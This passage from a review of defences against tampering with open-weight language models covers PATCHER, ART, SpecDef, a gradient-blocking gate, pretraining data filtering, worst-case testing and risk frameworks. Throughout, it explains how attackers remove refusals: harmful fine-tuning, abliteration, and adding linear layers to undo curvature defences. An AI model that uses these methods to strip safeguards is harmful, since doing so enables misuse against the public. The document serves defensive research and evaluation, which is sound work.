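| Vaccine | 72.6% | 78.5% | 84.5% |
| Booster | 57.4% | 68.2% | 77.7% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 92.1% | 97.0% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 37.1% | 71.4% |

Booster did about as well as ordinary refusal training, and Vaccine and TAR did worse. This is weaker evidence than a neutral test, because PATCHER's developers had an interest in their own method doing best. The settings may also have suited TAR badly, given how poorly it did. But Booster's result agrees with what Hossain and colleagues found in their full-strength attacks.

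PATCHER simulates a much longer attack than Booster does. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records how the weights moved. It then trains the original model for 1,000 steps to keep refusing even with that movement added to its weights. Because it reuses one simulated attack throughout, it needs only about twice as much compute as ordinary refusal training. The defence did not work well when the simulated attack lasted only 50 steps.

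PATCHER performed best when the attacker's harmful data came from the same collection as the developer's. When the attacker used ToxicDPO instead, PATCHER's advantage over ordinary refusal training was under five points on AdvBench, though it was larger on two other sets of prompts. The protection also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew, and a publisher can't control the source or size of that dataset.

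### Attacks without fine-tuning

Some defended models also fail without fine-tuning, because editing the weights directly (abliteration) or changing how the reply begins can bypass their refusals. Kuo and colleagues propose a partial remedy for abliteration, called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which a developer can combine with other defences. ART simulates abliteration during training. At intervals, it finds the layer where the edit would lower the harmful loss most. It then adjusts the weights to raise the harmful loss of the edited model, while a refusal loss keeps the unedited model refusing.

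On Gemma3-1B, ART lowered abliteration's success rate from 93% to 49%. Adding ART to SEAM lowered the rate from 80% to 64%, and adding it to TAR lowered the rate from 76% to 55%. Used alone, ART made the model refuse 11% of harmless instructions, up from none.

ART's main weakness is that it doesn't protect against fine-tuning on its own. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuning succeeded on 76.6% of harmful prompts without a defence and 76.8% with ART. TAR and ART together lowered the success rate to 43.0% for fine-tuning and 67.0% for abliteration, the best combination Kuo and colleagues tried against both attacks. The fine-tuning attack was also fairly mild, since only 100 of its 1,000 examples were harmful. Like TAR and PATCHER, ART is limited because it prepares the model for a simulated attack, and an attacker can choose a different one.

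### What a sound test needs

These studies suggest that a test should search over attack settings and report the worst case. The search should cover random seeds as well as learning rates, schedules and kinds of data, because an attacker needs only one successful run. An average can indicate how many attempts an attacker might need, which is how Hossain and colleagues use it, but it shouldn't be the main measure of security.

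A search over standard settings can still miss a weakness that is specific to one defence. Qi and colleagues found TAR's weakness by examining how the attacker's loss and gradients behaved in the first few training steps, then designed an attack around what they saw. They recommend that anyone who claims a defence is secure against attackers test it with attacks designed to defeat it. Neither Hossain and colleagues nor Zloczower and colleagues did this, so their results probably understate what a skilled attacker could achieve.

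Testers should also run a long attack and measure its success along the way. Zloczower and colleagues recommend a check from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model. The tester plots the attack's success against its length and confirms that doubling the length doesn't increase the success. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the result shows only that the defence lasted that long.

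An undefended model should go through the same attack, because a low score after an attack may mean only that the attack was weak. A model given further ordinary refusal training, the simplest available method, is also a useful comparison. PATCHER's developers included one and found that Vaccine and TAR did worse than it in their tests.

Testers need to measure capability before the attack, to see how much the defence has reduced it for honest users, and again afterwards, to see whether the attacker has a useful model. Hossain and colleagues' limit on lost capability compares a model with its own score before the attack, so it doesn't account for damage the defence has already done. The tests should include tasks that require writing an answer, since mathematics scores collapsed under TAR while multiple-choice scores fell far less.

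Designers should also say exactly what their defence is supposed to withstand. Qi and colleagues compare this to the ratings of safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can hold out for 15 minutes against an expert with a limited set of common tools. A similar rating for a model might specify the attacker's data, methods and budget, and would cover only attacks within those limits.

Training steps are a poor measure of an attacker's budget. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so even a large increase in the number of steps needed might not deter attackers. They consider it an open question whether the difficulty of obtaining good harmful data would slow attackers more. They also want tests to cover changes other than fine-tuning that can weaken safety, such as deleting weights, merging models and storing weights at lower precision.

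Developers have rarely run such tests before releasing a model. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with fine-tuning attacks before release. They warn that without shared tests, developers may miss serious risks and have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that happen to do well in an evaluation.

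## What can be promised once weights are public

A test can show that an attack breaks a defence, but not that every attack will fail. A publisher who wants to promise more needs either a proof or a release that leaves an attacker less to recover. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati and colleagues looked for a proof. They found a way to make fine-tuning extremely slow without changing the model's answers, but then proved that an attacker can undo the slowdown with modest resources.

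### Slowing training without changing the answers

The theory starts from a standard result about how many steps training needs. Let L be the steepest curvature of the loss, d the distance from the starting weights to a solution, and ε the acceptable gap between the final loss and the lowest possible one. If the loss is bowl-shaped, the best method that uses only gradients needs at most about

√(2Ld²/ε) steps

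Multiplying L by 10,000 therefore multiplies this number by 100, and with ordinary gradient descent the number grows even faster with L. In the earlier example with two weights, steepness along v likewise forced the attacker to use a small learning rate.

The formula is a worst-case guarantee. Raising L removes the assurance that training will be fast, but only experiments can show that a particular harmful run will be slow.

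To raise L, a publisher needs to know what controls it. Rosati and colleagues link it to singular values, the factors by which a weight matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. They look at the table of all second derivatives of the loss, which describes its curvature. In common architectures, parts of this table are products of three matrices, A, B and C, where B is one of the model's own weight matrices. They prove that

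L ≥ σ(A) × σ₁(B) × σ(C) × cos θ₁ × cos θ₂

Here σ₁(B) is the largest singular value of B, σ(A) and σ(C) are singular values of the other two matrices, and the cosines measure how well the three matrices line up. If they line up badly, a cosine can be close to zero and the bound is weak. Otherwise, increasing σ₁(B) raises the curvature by at least a proportional amount.

Their method, SpecDef, does this to a few layers before release. It multiplies the largest singular values of a weight matrix by a number α and inserts a new layer that cancels the change. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by 3. With α = 10,000, SpecDef makes it multiply by 30,000 and adds a layer that multiplies by 0.0001, so the output stays the same. But if a training step adds 0.001 to the new layer's multiplier, the pair multiplies by 33 instead of 3. An attacker has to use a learning rate small enough to avoid such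 jumps, and at that rate the rest of the model hardly learns.

SpecDef takes seconds to apply. Even with α set to a billion, it changed Llama-3.1-8B's scores on general benchmarks by at most one point. Rosati and colleagues used SpecDef to stretch 25 singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers, then tested two attacks on versions of this model. In one, they retrained a version after an earlier method had suppressed its hazardous biology knowledge. In the other, they trained the model on harmful answers. The table shows results at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, with three runs per setting. A run counts as collapsed if the model's perplexity at least doubled.

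| α | Biology accuracy after attack | Collapsed runs | Harmfulness after attack | Collapsed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no defence) | 65.8% | None | 0.65 | None |
| 1,000 | 24.3% | All | 0.62 | Some |
| 10,000 | 21.7% | All | 0.27 | Some |
| 1,000,000 | 20.1% | All | 0.03 | All |

Blocking harmful fine-tuning required a much larger α than blocking the relearning of biology. This fits the earlier finding that a model loses its refusals after very little training, so an attack may succeed before the model breaks down.

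A value of α that is too small can help the attacker. When Rosati and colleagues used LoRA to train GPT-OSS-20B at the lowest learning rate they tried, the undefended model took 580 steps to reach the target score. With α at 1,000, the runs took about 16 steps on average to reach the target or collapse, and the average final score was 0.67, above the target. With α at 10,000, every run collapsed. Larger singular values also produce larger gradients, which speed up learning as long as training remains stable.

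SpecDef slows harmless training as much as harmful training, so it does not meet the optional condition of trainability, which is that an immunised model can still be fine-tuned on harmless data. Rosati and colleagues hope that later methods can slow training only on particular kinds of data.

### Why an attacker can recover the speed

SpecDef leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so the weights the publisher started from behave identically to the released ones but train at normal speed. The only question is how much work an attacker must do to recover weights similar to the originals.

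SpecDef guarantees very little once the weights are public. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that someone can undo the defence by combining each stretched layer with the layer that cancels it. They didn't try to hide the added layers, because they also found an attack that works on a much broader class of defences.

The first part of the argument concerns how a publisher can raise curvature without limit while leaving the model's outputs the same. Rosati and colleagues assume that inputs have a limited size, and that there are limits on how much the parts of the network between the weight matrices can stretch their inputs and how sharply those parts can bend. They prove that, under these conditions, the publisher has to change the weight matrices, because nothing else in the network can supply unlimited curvature.

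The second part gives the cost of undoing such a change. If a network has n weight matrices and their largest singular value is M, an attacker can reduce it to

M^(1/k) by adding at most (k − 1) × n linear layers

Suppose the publisher has raised M to a million. With k = 3, the attacker replaces each matrix with three and brings the largest singular value down to 100. If the publisher squares M to a trillion, the attacker needs six matrices for each original one to get back to 100. The number of matrices the attacker needs therefore grows only with the logarithm of M, while computer arithmetic limits how far the publisher can raise M.

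In an experiment with one defended layer of Llama-3.1-8B, adding one layer undid an α of 100,000, and adding three undid an α of a billion. Defending every layer made the attack take more memory and time. For SmolLM2-360M, a very small model, an α of ten million forced the attacker to make the model about ten times as large, which raised memory use from 1.6 to 9.3 GB and the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. But the undefended model had lost its refusals within ten steps, so even a tenfold increase in compute would leave the attack easy to run.

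Changing the optimiser was less reliable, and an attacker who can change the network doesn't need to do it. Rosati and colleagues tried three optimisers that adjust to the shape of the loss. The best of them, Muon, overcame SpecDef at moderate strength and in one setting reached the target faster than it did without the defence, but it failed once α reached 100,000.

Rosati and colleagues conclude that any method that works by maximising training time is open to this attack, but their proof covers only methods that raise curvature while preserving the model's behaviour. They dismiss the other ways of slowing training, such as bad local minima, based on earlier theory and experiments. The proof also doesn't cover defences that change what the model knows.

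They say a slowdown can offer safety against accidents, because someone who isn't trying to defeat it won't add layers to the network, but it can't offer security against a skilled attacker. For that, they suggest three approaches from conventional computer security: hardware attestation, functional encryption, and model compilation. Hardware attestation lets a chip prove which software it is running, and functional encryption lets someone compute a permitted result from encrypted data without seeing the rest. They don't explain how model compilation would help. The first two would restrict what people can do with the weights, so the release would no longer be fully open.

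### Releases with a locked part

A publisher could lock a small part of a model and let people train the rest. *Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls this a partially protected open-weight release. It proposes locking a component called the Unidirectional Safety Gate, which lets the model answer as usual but stops it from learning from harmful examples.

The gate sits after the model's last main layer. The first part of the gate replaces the final hidden state h with

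O(h) = (hWhᵀ)h

where W is a fixed matrix. The expression in brackets is a single number, so this step changes the length of h but not its direction. The second part, the inverse adapter, restores the original length:

h = O(h) × (O(h) W O(h)ᵀ)^(−1/3)

Together the two parts leave the model's answers unchanged, but they can block the gradients that training sends backwards through them. Every term in the gradient of O(h) contains hW, so if hW is zero, no gradient reaches the earlier layers. The publisher therefore collects hidden states from harmful examples and chooses W so that hW is zero for those states and not for others.

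Suppose each hidden state has two numbers, and the second is zero in every harmful state, such as (5, 0). The publisher can choose a W that sets the first number to zero and keeps the second. For a harmless state of (3, 4), hW is (0, 4), hWhᵀ is 16 and O(h) is (48, 64). The inverse adapter divides O(h) by 16 to recover (3, 4). For a harmful state, hW is (0, 0) and the gradient vanishes, but O(h) is also zero, so the adapter can't recover the original state.

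Real models don't allow an exact solution for many examples anyway. Harmful hidden states vary so much that a suitable W existed for only 13 to 91 examples, depending on the model and dataset. Huang and colleagues therefore choose a W that makes hW small instead of zero, and add a rule to the training computation:

set the gradient to zero if ‖hW‖/‖h‖ ≤ τ

They set the threshold τ to the highest ratio found among the publisher's harmful examples, so that the gate blocks all of them.

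In six tests on Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B with the gate, harmful fine-tuning did not change the attack success rate. On one dataset, it raised the undefended Llama model's rate from 3.5% to 78%, while the gated model's rate stayed at 3.5%. The experiment nearly guarantees this result, so it is weak evidence that the gate works better than other offline defences. The publisher had already used the attacker's harmful examples to build the gate or set its threshold, so every gradient from them was zero and the model learned nothing from them.

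Even under these conditions, the gate also blocked 21% of harmless examples for Qwen and 31% for Llama on BeaverTails, the hardest of the three datasets.

Protection was much less certain when training moved the hidden states. Huang and colleagues trained the Qwen model further on different data from what they had used to set the threshold. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the gate kept working. At 4 × 10⁻⁵, it still blocked all the harmful reference examples but let only 59% of harmless ones through. At 3 × 10⁻⁴, it blocked none of the harmful examples. This is a serious weakness even if the gate stays locked, because an attacker chooses the learning rate.

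The gate also can't protect weights that come after it. The final matrix, which converts h into token scores, still receives gradients, and the attacks in the paper didn't train it. They trained only the last five main layers before the gate. The gate wouldn't stop abliteration either, because abliteration uses no gradients.

### What would enforce the lock

Huang and colleagues assume that the attacker can't remove, bypass or replace the gate. They mention freezing and encryption as possible protections but don't demonstrate either. Freezing is a setting in the training program, which the attacker controls. The rule that sets gradients to zero has the same problem, because it also runs in the attacker's software.

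Their most developed suggestion is to train one new layer to replace both the inverse adapter and the layer that follows it. Without this merge, removing the gate should do no damage, because its two parts cancel out. After the merge, deleting the first half of the gate would damage the model, because the new layer would be trained on distorted input. They describe this as a preliminary feasibility check with limited data and computation.

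Other researchers have considered stronger protections, such as split deployment, in which users run most of the model and the publisher keeps a few layers on a server. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct small private portions of a model, at least in the small models studied so far, but they don't know how much harder this becomes with larger models or when the publisher withholds more layers. Split deployment also makes the model slower, because the user's machine and the server have to communicate for every token.

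A publisher could instead tie the model to secure hardware that runs it only in an approved form. This would require specialised chips, which many users don't have. Homomorphic encryption could let people run an encrypted model without being able to read its weights, but existing systems can handle only tens of millions of parameters in practice. GPT-OSS-20B has several hundred times as many.

Each of these locks gives the publisher back some of the control a provider has. A server that holds the last layers could withhold harmful gradients, and secure hardware could enforce a particular loss function. Casper and colleagues note that such releases aren't open-weight in the usual sense, because users can't run the whole model independently. They see these releases mainly as a stage before full release, when the lock would be removed.

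### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A publisher can avoid the need to lock away dangerous information by leaving it out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the same amount of text, some with and some without material related to biological threats.

They filtered the training data in two stages. The first was a simple search for key terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 scientific documents on hazardous biology. More than 90% of the training documents passed this search, and a small classifier then selected which of the rest to remove. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. The strongest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the search had flagged, about 8% of documents in the main training data.

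Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so the benchmark can overstate what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and filtering didn't lower their scores on general benchmarks.

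O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the filtered models by training them on the 24,453 documents for two epochs, or about 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. They report that the models resisted substantially throughout, more than ten times as much as with the other methods they tested, which suppress knowledge after training. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back, although it quickly defeated the other methods.

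Rosati and colleagues got less encouraging results. When they attacked the strongly filtered model at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, its accuracy on hazardous biology rose from 40.8% to 61.8% in about 126 steps. At 10⁻⁵, accuracy reached only 47.6% after 510 steps. O'Brien and colleagues used a learning rate between these two. The stricter questions in *Deep Ignorance* may explain part of the difference, since a model can improve on an ordinary multiple-choice test without learning much biology. But choosing the longest answer would score well below 61.8%. Until someone runs both attacks with the same questions and training data, the 10,000-step figure should not be treated as a general guarantee.

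Even the 10,000-step attack took only 17 hours on two high-end processors. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good training data may be a bigger obstacle than computation, since the documents and test questions they used had cost their creators over $200,000 to produce. Documents with dangerous instructions would probably be harder to assemble. O'Brien and colleagues do not settle how much of this data an attacker would need.

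An attacker can also avoid retraining by putting the information in the model's prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well with the abstract because they had learned to read and reason about scientific text, and could apply those skills to an unfamiliar document.

Adding circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activations on hazardous text, made the filtered models worse at using the abstracts. But no model withstood fine-tuning combined with an abstract in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document could also read it without the model's help. A model could still save that person time or explain something they don't understand.

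### Why filtering doesn't preserve refusals

Filtering works for knowledge because a model can't easily infer a specific laboratory finding from unrelated text. An attacker has to supply each fact that the training data lacks. The work this takes depends on how much information is missing, and rearranging the weights can't avoid it, so the proof about convergence rates doesn't apply to filtering.

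Removing a refusal requires very little information, because most of the model's training has already taught it to answer questions. Harmful fine-tuning only has to make it answer where it would have refused, and ten examples can be enough. A publisher can't filter out the ability to answer questions without making the model useless.

Answering many harmful requests also takes no rare knowledge. A model that can write a persuasive letter can write a fraudulent one, and a model that can find software bugs can help someone exploit them. Casper and colleagues list hacking as one area where it is unclear whether filtering can separate harmful abilities from useful ones.

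The experimental evidence fits this explanation. Two other groups filtered toxic and generally harmful text from pretraining data and then trained their models to refuse. Some of these models were easier to attack with prompts than unfiltered ones, possibly because a model needs some exposure to harmful text to recognise a harmful request. O'Brien and colleagues tested several models from one of these groups and found no consistent improvement in resistance to fine-tuning. They hypothesise that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply.

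O'Brien and colleagues also tested filtering on only one subject, with fairly weak models that they had not trained to follow instructions. Larger models might infer more of the missing information from the remaining data. Casper and colleagues cite a finding that one form of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, and say that results may depend heavily on how developers filter. A developer who finds a gap in the filter after training may also have to start over.

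### Assuming the safeguards will fail

A developer can decide whether to publish a model by assuming that someone will remove its refusals and asking how dangerous it would then be. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) describes such a test, which the company ran before releasing gpt-oss.

OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it as an agent to solve capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They then compared the results with those of other open and closed models.

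The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI o3, a closed model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. It might have slightly extended what open-weight models could do in biology. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

This kind of test doesn't depend on how long a defence lasts. Web access also lets it check for the weakness that O'Brien and colleagues found in filtered models, since the model could look up what it didn't know. But the result depends on how strong the attack was. A year later, someone else might find a better training method or connect the model to better tools, and the developer can't withdraw the weights. The test also covered only two subjects, so it provides little evidence about fraud or harassment, where losing refusals may matter more than gaining ability.

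Few developers publish tests like this. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports for ten widely downloaded families of models released between January and October 2025, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3. The reports for six mentioned choosing training data for safety, sometimes in a sentence or two. Only the gpt-oss report described tests with tampering, and none of the ten mentioned training the model to resist it. Developers may have done work they didn't report, but most of these models come with no published evidence of how they behave after an attack.

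### What risk frameworks recommend

The more recent *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) goes further and says that developers should treat worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before an open-weight release. This voluntary framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its own models.

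Tse and colleagues recommend judging a model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it, and therefore setting the limit on dangerous capabilities lower than for a closed model. The tests should cover changes besides fine-tuning, such as merging the model with another. Auditors should have full access to the weights. Developers should repeat the relevant tests whenever the training data, the methods or the model's tools change significantly.

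The framework sorts models into three groups. If the risk would be acceptable even with the safeguards removed, the developer can publish the weights. If the risk is tolerable only with controls in place, the developer should restrict access or release the model in stages. If the model crosses a red line, such as a specified level of biological risk, the developer should suspend the release. The framework relies little on hardened refusals, which is consistent with the evidence about how quickly they fail.

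Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026, citing the risk of misuse. It first let selected security organisations evaluate the model under controlled conditions, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. While a model is available only as a service, the developer can monitor use and fix problems. The developer loses that control when the weights become public, so the benefit of staging depends on what it learns beforehand and whether it is willing to withhold them.

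Tse and colleagues also recommend comparing a new model with what people can already obtain. If existing models are just as capable, publishing another adds little risk. This comparison is reasonable for one release, but they warn that small increases in risk can add up over many. A developer who always compares a model with the latest open alternative could help raise the overall risk considerably, even if each release adds only a little.

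Other bodies ask for some of the same things. Tse and colleagues report that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for adversarial testing and incident reports from developers of the most capable open models. China's national cybersecurity standards committee wants developers and open-source communities to agree on prohibited uses and tell users about the risks. None of these measures restores a developer's control over copies already downloaded.

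### Ready-made models without refusals

Most people who want an unrestricted model can download one that someone else has already modified. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, but they don't give an exact number or say how many people use these models. For comparison, gpt-oss-120b had more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main public host.

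Tse and colleagues note that a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download and run. If a defence raises the cost of an attack from $20 to $20,000, it will stop nearly everyone from doing the work themselves, but it will fail against all of them if one person pays and shares the weights. The same applies to filtered models, though that person would also have to supply the missing knowledge.

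Public hosts could remove such models only after finding them. Casper and colleagues say platforms such as Hugging Face struggle to identify models that break their rules, partly because of the number of uploads and the cost of testing each one. Methods that trace a modified model to its original could help, but checking a whole platform with current techniques would take millions of comparisons. Licence terms are no more dependable, since Tse and colleagues report that restrictions on the original model often don't carry over when someone uploads a modified copy.
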